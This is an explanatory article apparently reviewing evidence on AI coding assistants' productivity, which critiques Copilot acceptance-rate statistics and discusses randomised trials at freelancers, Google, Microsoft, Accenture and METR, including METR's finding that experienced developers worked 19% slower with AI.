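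In its February announcement, GitHub attributed the rise in the share of code that came from Copilot, from 27% at the June 2022 launch to 46%, to the upgraded model. Dohmke and colleagues emphasise learning when they discuss their charts, but in their section on the economy they also attribute the growth in Copilot's contribution to "product improvements".

The table below shows what three announcements would mean for a tool with a 30% acceptance rate. The first row covers only the original filter, on the assumption that "unwanted" suggestions are ones the programmer would have rejected. The July figures come from GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023).

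| Announced | Change | Reported effect | A 30% rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Filter in the editor | 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions | 31.0% |
| July 2023 | New model and better filtering | 6% relative rise in acceptance | 31.8% |
| October 2025 | New model | 12% rise in acceptance | 33.6% |

The two later upgrades came too late to affect the 2023 paper, but they suggest how much a single release can change acceptance rates. Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise from 28.9% to 32.1% to learning. This is an 11% increase, about the same as the October 2025 upgrade produced. Both upgrades also delivered suggestions faster, by 13% in July 2023 and 35% in October 2025, so programmers had less time to move on before seeing them.

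Some increase in acceptance rates over time is almost inevitable because of how GitHub releases new models. It tests them on live users, with acceptance rate as one of its measures, and releases them only when the improvements are statistically significant. A version that lowers the rate without improving anything else is unlikely to reach most users.

Even with upgrades and learning, the early climb in acceptance rates seems to have levelled off soon after the data in the paper end. The 2023 figures imply a rise of about one point per month of use, which would take a user past 40% after 14 months. Zoominfo began giving its developers Copilot in September 2023, and 14 months later they were accepting 33% of suggestions. Zoominfo is only one company, though, and some of its developers may have started late.

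### What a filter does to the rate

A filter that hides some suggestions raises the acceptance rate whenever programmers would have accepted the hidden suggestions less often than average. Suppose they accept 27 of every 100 suggestions, and a new filter hides 20 of the 100, including 2 that they would have accepted. They now accept 25 of 80, so the acceptance rate rises from 27% to 31%, even though they get slightly less code from the tool.

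This sort of selection affects every published rate, because tools already hide many completions. De Moor and colleagues report that JetBrains's cloud-based tool shows only about a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Users accept about 30% of the completions they see, or roughly 10 of every 100 that fit. The acceptance rate could rise or fall a lot if JetBrains changed how many completions the tool showed.

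Blocking explains only part of the rise in acceptance rate from 18.4% to 34.2% that Al Awad and colleagues saw after adding their filter. When they tested the filter on past suggestions that they had not used to train it, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. Before the filter, 100 requests led to 18.4 acceptances and 81.6 rejections. Applying the two percentages leaves 17.8 acceptances and 47.7 rejections, so blocking alone would raise the rate to roughly 27%. The same calculation implies that the filter should block 35% of all requests, as it did in live use.

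The filter therefore seems to have worked as designed and to account for about 9 of the 16 points. Hiding suggestions does not directly produce new acceptances, yet developers accepted 486 suggestions after the change, up from 427, even though they made fewer requests. Learning could plausibly explain the other 7 points. Most of the nine regular users had never used an AI tool inside their editor before, and the researchers couldn't rule out factors such as familiarity with the plugin and the type of task.

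### Who is left in the data

The average acceptance rate can also rise because people leave. If two groups of 100 programmers all see the same number of suggestions, and one group accepts 20% and the other 40%, the overall rate is 30%. If half of the first group then stops using the tool, 50 people at 20% and 100 at 40% remain, and the overall rate rises to 33%, though none of them accepts more suggestions than before. This selection effect is called survivorship. It arises when dissatisfied users leave, so that a larger share of those who remain in the data are satisfied.

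This might explain the Copilot trend. If all users belonged to one of these two types, a rise from 28.9% to 32.1% would require about half of the less enthusiastic users, or a quarter of all users, to quit. That is a large loss in three months, though not absurd for a new subscription product. Dohmke and colleagues do not report how many users left. The overall rate would rise by the same amount if the less enthusiastic users stayed but turned Copilot off half the time, because they would see half as many suggestions.

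The people at the right-hand end of the chart were also all relatively early adopters, who may have been keener from their first day. Anyone with six months of use by June 2023 had started by December 2022, while the figures for the first three months could include people who signed up in the spring.

Comparing each person with their own past largely solves both problems, so the unpublished fixed-effects estimate would be more informative than the published one. Some bias would remain, because people whose acceptance rate is rising may be more likely to keep using the tool and so contribute more of the later data.

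### New work and new features

Acceptance rates also depend on what people are working on. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, a stricter version of JavaScript. Consider a hypothetical team that accepts 30% of suggestions in Python and 20% in TypeScript. If Python's share of the suggestions rises from 50% to 80%, the team's overall acceptance rate will rise from 25% to 28%.

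In the logs that Jiang and colleagues studied, accepted suggestions also tended to have less code before them than rejected ones. A team starting a new product, with many short files, might therefore see its acceptance rate rise and then fall as the files grow. Accepted suggestions also tended to come after a longer gap since the previous suggestion, and were more common in projects that already had a high acceptance rate. On average, they came from older versions of the editor, for no obvious reason. These are correlations from one company, but any of them could change a monthly average acceptance rate even if no one became more skilled.

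New features can lower the acceptance rate as well as raise it. GitHub trains a separate model for Copilot's next edit suggestions. If a programmer sees 1,000 ordinary completions a month and accepts 300, the acceptance rate is 30%. If the editor then also offers 500 next edit suggestions a month and the programmer accepts 100 of them, a dashboard that combines the two will show a rate of 27%, even though the programmer is accepting a third more suggestions.

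### Weekday and weekend programmers

The acceptance rate also follows a weekly pattern, which shows how a change in who is using a tool can look like a change in behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found that, over four weeks in early 2022, Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours (defined as 7 am to 4 pm Pacific time), 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. All three differences were statistically significant.

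People may be more relaxed at the weekend and accept suggestions more readily, or different people may be programming then, on personal projects that are easier to write suggestions for. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted acceptance from how concentrated a user's activity was on weekdays, whether the suggestion came on a weekday, and how usual that type of day was for the user.

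Users' habits affected acceptance rates much more than the day itself. Weekdays lowered acceptance by only 0.4 points. Other things being equal, users whose work was most concentrated on weekdays had an acceptance rate 3.5 points lower than those whose work was least concentrated on them. Working on a type of day that was usual for the user, rather than an unusual one, raised acceptance by up to 2.1 points. Results for working hours were similar, although the effect of the hour itself was too small to distinguish from zero.

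For someone who normally programs only on weekdays, the equation predicts that acceptance will fall by 1.7 points at the weekend. They gain 0.4 points because it isn't a weekday but lose 2.1 because the day is unusual for them. The average across all users is 2.3 points higher at weekends because people who regularly program at weekends accept more suggestions. The higher average therefore doesn't show that weekends make each person more willing to accept suggestions.

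A gap of 2.3 points is about 70% of the 3.2-point rise that Dohmke and colleagues found between users' first three months and their next three. A company comparing a normal month with one full of public holidays could easily see a difference of about a point for this reason alone.

### From 10 users to 250

*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger rise for DeputyDev, an assistant that the Indian online pharmacy Tata 1mg built for its 300 engineers. The company introduced DeputyDev's code-writing feature in March 2025. Over six months, the acceptance rate rose from 4.7% to 38.0%, while the number of users grew from 10 to 250 and monthly requests from 1,445 to 376,943.

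The starting rate of 4.7% is very unreliable because DeputyDev generated only about 3,000 lines of code in March. If the monthly rate counts lines, as the paper's breakdown by seniority does, 4.7% is about 140 lines accepted by ten people. One engineer trying out the tool on a throwaway problem could have changed the rate substantially.

Learning by those first ten people cannot explain the rise, because by August they made up at most 4% of users. If everyone used the tool equally, the original ten could still have been accepting only 4.7% of suggestions in August, as long as the other 240 accepted 39.4%. The later users may have learned quickly or accepted far more from the start. The paper also says the rate held steady at 35% to 38% while use grew enormously, which looks more like a jump followed by a plateau than a gradual learning curve.

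The tool was changing too. DeputyDev at first took two to three seconds to respond, which Kumar and colleagues considered too slow for interactive work, and the team cut this to under half a second. They also fixed stability problems that engineers had complained about, and the mix of AI models the tool used changed. For a time DeputyDev could accept suggestions automatically, but the team disabled this because it led to quality problems. The paper does not date most of these changes, so they can't be matched to the monthly acceptance rates.

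Acceptance may also have risen because engineers changed how they used the tool. In Chat mode they discuss a problem with the assistant and can copy code from its answers, while in Act mode the assistant edits the project directly and they accept or reject the changes. DeputyDev's figures count copying separately from acceptance. Copying peaked at 21% in May and then fell to between 10% and 12%, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as a move towards Act mode. If so, some of the rise in acceptance came from engineers accepting code in Act mode that they would previously have copied from Chat mode. In a July survey, however, 76% of engineers said they preferred Chat mode, so this shift may have been smaller than the copying figures suggest.

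Survivorship seems less likely to matter here, because Kumar and colleagues report that 94.2% of users stayed. However, they also report that active use fell from a peak of 83% of engineers to about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Learning could still be part of the explanation, since the paper describes engineers needing time and good experiences before they trusted the tool. Monthly acceptance rates for the original ten users would help show how much they learned, but the paper reports only the average for all users.

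## Randomised trials of access to an assistant

Tata 1mg's logs record what its engineers accepted from DeputyDev, but not what they would have written without it. A randomised trial can estimate this by comparing people who have the assistant with a control group randomly assigned to work without it.

Month-to-month changes make acceptance rates hard to interpret, but they matter much less in a randomised trial because a month of holidays, for example, slows both groups. If GitHub upgrades Copilot halfway through a trial, only the group with Copilot benefits, but that benefit is part of the effect of having Copilot during those months.

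Some researchers set everyone the same exercise and time how long they take. Others hand out assistant licences at random inside a company and count what people produce in their ordinary jobs. The company trials measure real work, but their results are noisier than the fairly precise timings from the artificial exercises.

### An HTTP server in 71 minutes

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with Copilot finished a single exercise 55.8% faster than those without it. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, this became the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covers.

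In May and June 2022, researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, a website for contract work, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual. Everyone had to write a small HTTP server, a program that responds to web browsers' requests for pages, in JavaScript. It didn't have to connect to a network, only read a request as text and return the right reply as text, such as the contents of a file, or a 404 error if the file didn't exist. Participants could see the 12 automatic tests their code had to pass, and were timed until it passed them all.

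People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for people without it. "55.8% faster" therefore means 55.8% less time, and at that pace a programmer could write 2.3 times as many simple servers in a day. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%, or from about 34 to 143 minutes saved.

These averages include only people who finished. Thirty-five did so in each group, which is 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the other 25 people weakens the randomisation a little and could bias the comparison in either direction. Copilot would look worse if it helped some struggling programmers to finish slowly, because they would raise their group's average time, and better if it misled others so badly that they gave up, because they would be left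 out of the average.

Participants also had a strong reason to hurry. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour, $80 for finishing in 61 to 90 minutes and $20 for anything over 150 minutes, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. After 150 minutes the pay stopped falling, so people who were still stuck could take a long break without losing pay, and the break would count towards their time. This may have lengthened the slowest times. Four people took more than 300 minutes, all of them in the control group. Peng and colleagues report that their result holds without these four, but the effect must be smaller, because the remaining 31 people in the control group would average less than 143 minutes. The time saved would then be 50% at most.

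After the exercise, the Copilot group estimated on average that the tool had made them 35% more productive. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, guessed that it would have made them 35% more productive too.

### A ten-file change at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave a more realistic exercise to 96 software engineers at Google, where the researchers also worked. Half of the engineers switched on three AI features, which the other half switched off: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting a change in plain English. Everyone started from an unfinished change with ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that logs messages from a made-up product. They had to navigate unfamiliar code, edit several kinds of file and get the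 tests to pass, using Google's internal tools.

The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without, a saving of 16%. The researchers' best estimate is a 21% saving, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. This estimate is higher because they analysed the logarithm of each time, which gives very slow sessions less weight, and adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups. The abstract describes the saving as significant, which is true in a simple comparison of the two groups, but the 21% estimate just misses the usual threshold.

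The adjustment was needed because, by chance, the AI group included more people who coded for at least five hours a day (44%, against 28% of the control group, by their own reports). People who coded that much took about a third less time in either group. Without adjusting for such personal differences, the estimated time saving is 26%. Randomisation makes groups alike on average, but a gap like this is quite common with 48 people in each group.

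All of Google's engineers already had access to these features, so some people in the control group had to work without tools they were used to. That may have slowed them more than never having had the tools.

Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower than Peng and colleagues' mainly because full-time Google engineers differ from freelancers. That is plausible, but the exercise and the tools also differed, and two trials aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. The confidence intervals also overlap between 21% and 40%, so the true savings may not have been very different.

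### What a timed exercise leaves out

Participants in both exercises received exact instructions on what to build, and their work counted as finished when it passed the tests. In a company, somebody first has to find out what the customer wants, and tests rarely cover everything that matters. A programmer may spend a morning discovering that a reported bug is a misunderstanding, and Copilot's completions would be little help with that.

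The HTTP server task especially favours an assistant because the program is small and standard, doesn't have to fit existing code, and resembles many published examples a model could have learned from. The Google exercise is closer to ordinary work, but the researchers still had to keep it under three hours, and they note that real problems often have no definitive solution.

Neither trial measured what happened to the code afterwards. A server that passes 12 tests may be insecure or unreadable, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine quality. No colleague had to review the code, so both results leave out any extra time reviewers might spend on AI-written code. The exercises could also understate the benefit, since the freelancers had only a one-minute introduction to Copilot and people may get better at using it.

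### Random licences at three companies

In the other kind of trial, people do their normal jobs. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three such trials totalling 4,867 developers. They found that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26.08%. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot, then shared the data. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft.

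Microsoft and Accenture chose at random who could use Copilot immediately and who had to wait several months. A third company, a manufacturer, randomised the order in which teams got access but invited everyone within about six weeks, so the early teams had little time to become more productive than the later ones.

| Company | Trial | Developers analysed | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Standard error | Weight in combined estimate |
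|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,521 | +27.38% | 12.88 | 64% |
| Accenture | July–Dec 2023 | 316 | +17.94% | 18.72 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,030 | +54.03% | 42.63 | 6% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26.08% | 10.3 | |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For Microsoft, the interval runs from 2% to 53%. For the other two companies it includes zero, and for the manufacturer it runs from a fall of 30% to a rise of 138%. The combined interval is 6% to 46%. Copilot probably raised the number of pull requests, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gain was modest or very large.

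The 26% estimate mostly reflects results from Microsoft, so the evidence is narrower than the total of 4,867 developers suggests. Cui and colleagues weight each company's estimate by its precision, and the weights in the table follow from the standard errors. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but received only 6% of the weight.

Accenture began an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues exclude this trial from their main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

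### From being offered Copilot to using it

Many developers who could have used Copilot did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. By April the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. At Accenture, where developers also had training and encouragement from managers, take-up levelled off at a little over 60%.

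The trials randomised the offer of Copilot, not its use. Comparing the people who signed up with everyone else would bring back the selection effect that randomisation is meant to remove. Cui and colleagues therefore compare everyone offered Copilot with everyone who was not, then scale up the difference to allow for those who ignored the offer.

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 randomly chosen programmers, of whom 40 use it, and withholds it from another 100. In a month the first group merges 1,040 pull requests and the second merges 1,000, so the effect of the offer is 4%. If the offer made no difference to the 60 people who didn't use the assistant, the 40 users account for all 40 extra pull requests, or one each. The control group averages 10 per programmer, so the effect of using the assistant is 10%. Dividing the effect of the offer by the take-up gives the same answer (4%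 / 0.4 = 10%). If some of the control group also use the assistant, the divisor is the difference in take-up between the groups.

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and the random offer is the "instrument". It is valid only if the offer has no effect except through use of the tool. At Accenture, encouragement from a manager might have made people work harder whether or not they opened Copilot, and the extra work would then be wrongly counted as an effect of Copilot. The estimate also applies only to people who use the tool because they receive the offer, and those who ignored every email might have gained less or more from it.

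Cui and colleagues report both effects for the months before the control groups had access.

| Company | Effect of the offer (standard error) | Effect of use (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first 29 weeks | +3.9% (3.8) | +22.2% (22.0) |
| Accenture, first 21 weeks | +9.4% (9.7) | +18.7% (19.0) |
| Combined | +4.7% (3.6) | +20.2% (14.4) |

A manager who bought licences for everyone at the start of these trials should have expected a gain of about 4.7%, although the gain would rise as more people took up the offer. Scaling the estimate to account for take-up makes it larger but does not strengthen the evidence, because the standard error grows by about the same factor. At Microsoft both grow almost sixfold, because so few people used Copilot for most of the trial.

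Unlike the effects in this table, the 26% estimate is statistically significant. It uses a longer period and gives more weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the two groups. For Microsoft, it therefore relies heavily on a short stretch around March 2023, between the reminders and the end of the trial. This is reasonable, because weeks when hardly anyone used Copilot provide little evidence of its effects. But without the weighting, the combined estimate over the same longer period falls to 19%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Nobody registered an analysis plan before the trials began, so the 26% warrants some caution.

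The estimates also changed between drafts. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version that gave increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) write in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that some field experiments find no significant change in pull requests while others find an increase. They cite a 2024 report by Cui and colleagues for one finding and the later paper for the other, so part of the apparent disagreement is between two stages of the same research project.

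Cui and colleagues also show what the companies might have concluded without the randomisation. A difference-in-differences comparison of people who had adopted Copilot with people who had not gives an increase of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer, compared with trial estimates of 27%, 18% and 54%. The comparison of adopters has a combined estimate of 6% and a standard error of under 2 percentage points. This looks far more precise than the trial result, but the standard error doesn't account for whatever led people to adopt Copilot when they did. The trial estimates are too noisy to prove that the other figures are wrong, but the bias doesn't seem to run in one direction, so a company couldn't simply reduce its own before-and-after figures by a fixed amount.

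Microsoft's telemetry gives another reason not to treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of a productive developer. Developers who had completed fewer pull requests than the median before the trial accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions, while the more productive half accepted 24.2%.

### What a pull request counts

Before the trials, developers in the control groups completed 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture. Cui and colleagues explain that each pull request takes longer at Accenture because changes there usually go into a client's live system and must pass several stages of review. The lower count therefore does not mean that Accenture's developers did proportionally less work. From these baselines, an increase of 27% at Microsoft is about one extra pull request a month per developer, while 18% at Accenture is about one extra a year.

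Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company because teams have settled habits. That may be true in general, but the number of pull requests would also rise if Copilot led developers to split their work into smaller pieces, or if they worked longer hours, which the trials did not record.

Pull requests are also rare enough to make the data noisy. Microsoft's developers completed none in about 63% of weeks, and Accenture's completed none in about 87%. But one Microsoft developer completed 892 in a single week, presumably with automation.

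Other measures only partly agree. Across Microsoft and Accenture, builds rose by a statistically significant 38%, but the 14% rise in commits was not significant. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program, so more builds could mean more work or just more trial and error. At Accenture, builds rose by 92% while the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which suggests that developers were accepting code and running it to see whether it worked. At Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests than before. Quality may have suffered at Accenture but not at Microsoft, although both companies' figures are rough.

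### Three weeks of diaries at Microsoft

A smaller trial compared the beliefs of Microsoft's engineers with their telemetry. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024, *Dear Diary*) surveyed 228 engineers in the summer of 2023 and randomly split those new to Copilot into two groups. One group was to use Copilot for three weeks and the other was to avoid AI coding tools. A third group, already using Copilot, carried on as before. The engineers answered the same questions about AI at the start and end, and Microsoft's own researchers collected 1,235 daily diaries, along with telemetry for those three weeks and the six weeks before.

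Among engineers who received Copilot, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, apparently out of 5, and liking for the tools rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Trust in the tools did not change significantly.

Engineers given Copilot also became more likely to agree that they had a unique set of technical skills, but so did the control group. Over the same three weeks, the average rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the Copilot group and from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group. Butler and colleagues suggest that AI was constantly in the news at the time, and that the engineers were becoming more confident as they saw what it couldn't do. Without a control group, researchers would probably have attributed the increase to Copilot.

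The telemetry shows no significant effect on pull requests, lines of code changed or time spent programming. The estimated difference in pull requests was 0.1, well within what chance would produce. The engineers' own accounts were much more favourable. The researchers sorted 99 written answers into 129 remarks, and according to the results section, 84% of the remarks were positive. The abstract instead gives 84% as the share of participants who reported positive changes in how they worked. Many engineers wrote that Copilot saved time or spared them repetitive code, while one complained, "It slows me down and gets in the way."

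The engineers may still have been right despite this contrast. Three weeks is a short time to detect a change in pull requests, and some participants were on holiday, on call or in planning meetings for much of it. Those with access to Copilot mentioned using AI in only 56% of their diaries. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers spent 21% of their working time coding. At that share, even a tool that cut coding time by 55.8% would free less than 12% of the week. An engineer could notice and enjoy that saving without completing more pull requests.

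Some people in both groups also did not follow their instructions. About a quarter of the control group tried AI, and about a quarter of those given Copilot never used it. With 75% of one group and 25% of the other using AI, a tool that raised its users' output by 26% would produce a difference of only 13% between the groups. The final analysis of beliefs avoids this dilution by excluding people who did not comply, but excluding them partly undoes the randomisation. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender at the start, but by the end women made up 10 of the 35 people in the Copilot group and 3 of the 29 in the control group. The study began with more than 200 people, and only these 64 remained in the randomised comparison.

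### Few trials of access to agents

The company trials all took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code at the cursor, and the Google exercise used 2024 tools that could also edit code on request. These results give little idea of what a developer gains from an agent that can turn a bug report into a finished pull request.

Very few randomised trials have tested agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) noted that all the productivity studies it reviewed had examined completion or chat. METR, a research organisation, has run trials that include agents, but these randomise individual tasks rather than access to the tool. There seems to be no published equivalent of Cui and colleagues' work for agents, in which a company gives them to some of its developers at random and makes others wait.

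Randomised trials of access have become harder to run. Butler and colleagues had only "a small window of opportunity" to find engineers who had never used Copilot, and Microsoft's larger trial ended early because the control group wanted access. When Microsoft introduced agents that work in a text terminal in early 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied the results without randomisation. They compared what engineers who chose to use the agents did with an estimate of what those engineers would have done without them. Even a new trial might not show how much better one model is than another because, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, randomised field experiments have compared having AI with not having it.

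The most informative agent trial so far is another set exercise. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that would only explain syntax and show generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The gap would probably have been smaller against an ordinary chatbot, which would have written much more of the game. On the other hand, the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model well behind those available by late 2026.

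Unlike the earlier exercises, this trial also measured how well students knew their own code. They answered 12 questions about it without looking at it, and those who had used the agent scored much lower. They then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did little better, even though they started with more complete games. When the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent group did worse. If the trial had ended after the first task, it would have recorded only the gain from using the agent.

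*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a small comparison in industry. Robotics engineers worked on tasks with and without an agent on two days. Only one task, with a lot of repetitive code, went at least as well with the agent on both days. The engineers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day, after the researchers had also reconfigured the agent. As with Copilot's rising acceptance rates, the improvement may have come partly from the people and partly from the tool.

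## Randomised trials on developers' own tasks

METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, designed a trial that timed programmers, as in a set exercise, while they did real work, as in a company trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their own tasks when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still thought, on average, that it had.

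### A list, two forecasts and a coin toss

In METR's design, each developer first lists tasks for an open-source project they already work on, such as bugs to fix and features to add. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decides whether AI is allowed for that task. When it is allowed, developers can use any AI tools, or none if they doubt AI would help. When it isn't, they can't use any, including Copilot's inline suggestions. Developers do the tasks in any order, record their screens and submit pull requests for review as usual. They report how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

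One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library. Its function for splitting text into sentences returned the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin toss to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The outcome is the average time for AI-allowed tasks divided by the average time for AI-disallowed tasks, minus one. If the averages are 119 and 100 minutes, the effect is +19%. To reduce noise, Becker and colleagues estimate this ratio with a regression that takes account of how long the developer expected each task to take:

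log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19%. The adjustment for forecasts matters because the AI-allowed tasks happened to look harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for these tasks without AI, against 106 for the others. Comparing average times without this adjustment gives a slowdown of 34%.

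Listing the tasks before they are randomly assigned prevents AI from inflating the result. Suppose a developer lists a login bug, then uses AI to write a fix of 300 lines instead of 100 and splits it into three pull requests. A company counting lines or pull requests would record three times the output, while METR would record one fixed bug and the minutes it took.

A task can still grow after the developer has listed it, for example if AI makes it easy to add more tests. On AI-allowed tasks, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, though this could be due to chance. But the slowdown from AI was smaller among developers who said it had expanded their tasks than among the others. If bigger tasks explained the slowdown, one would expect the opposite. A fixed list also leaves out work that people would take on only because they have AI. METR has since distinguished between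 AI's effects on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, which can differ substantially.

### Slower, but convinced otherwise

In the first trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. When they used AI, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for programming. Cursor offered both chat and an agent.

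Becker and colleagues also described the study to outside experts and paid them for accurate predictions of the result.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

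The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the rest. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger where they predicted smaller savings. However, they expected AI to save time overall, and it slowed them down.

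The developers barely changed their estimates after finishing the tasks, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who spends two hours on a bug with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Each developer also gave a single overall estimate after the study, covering weeks of work.

This optimism may have caused some of the slowdown. Developers could ignore AI whenever it was unhelpful, so access to it should not have slowed them down if they judged the tools correctly and cared only about speed. Some may have cared about more than speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

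### Accepting 44% and still losing time

According to Cursor's records, the 13 developers whose subscriptions METR provided accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Early Copilot users accepted 27% of its suggestions. The two rates count different things, but a company that judged its tools by acceptance rate would probably have been pleased with Cursor, even though its developers took longer to finish their work.

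In 44 screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, that would be about 15 minutes, nearly as long as the 19-minute slowdown. These activities don't fully explain the slowdown, because developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle a little more often, while they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up. The people labelling the recordings started with the shorter ones, so the percentages may not hold for longer tasks.

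The formula for whether a suggestion saves time also applies here, with prompting and waiting added to the reading time. Suppose a piece of code takes 20 minutes to write by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting and reviewing the result takes 6 minutes, and an accepted result needs 8 minutes of cleaning up. With a 44% acceptance rate, the expected time is 6 + 0.44 × 8 + 0.56 × 20, or 20.7 minutes, which is slightly slower than working without AI. The developer would break even if they accepted half of the results (6 / (20 − 8)).

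Those times are invented, but the developers' accounts suggest that rejecting and accepting AI-generated code both took a lot of time. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all of its changes and starting again by hand. All of the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and three quarters read every line.

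Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two are the developers' optimism and the AI's unreliable output. The other three concern the setting: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex (1.1 million lines of code on average), and much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down. One developer complained that the AI didn't know that a particular line had to stay for the code to keep working with older versions. Another compared it to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

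The timings give some support for this. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they had done many times before, but a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. The comparisons between types of task rely on little data, and the researchers call them speculative. Of the other 16 possible reasons for the slowdown, they judged ten unclear and six unlikely.

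### How solid is the 19%?

The trial had only sixteen developers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data, then recalculated the interval with a method better suited to such a small sample. The new interval runs from 0.2% less time to 42% more, so it just includes zero. Lijo also estimates that a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain, and there is slight doubt about whether AI slowed these developers at all. The trial is much better evidence against the 24% time saving they had predicted, which is far outside both intervals.

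The figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose two tasks would each take 60 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. On a logarithmic scale, the halving and the doubling cancel out, so the average effect is zero. But the total time rises from 120 minutes to 150, or 25%. METR's 19% slowdown is a logarithmic average. Lijo calculated the change in total hours, which would matter more to an employer paying for them. With the same adjustment for forecasts, the slowdown was 24%. This figure is higher mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI.

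AI can slow developers down on average without slowing most tasks. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so the data can't show how many would have gone faster under the other condition. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

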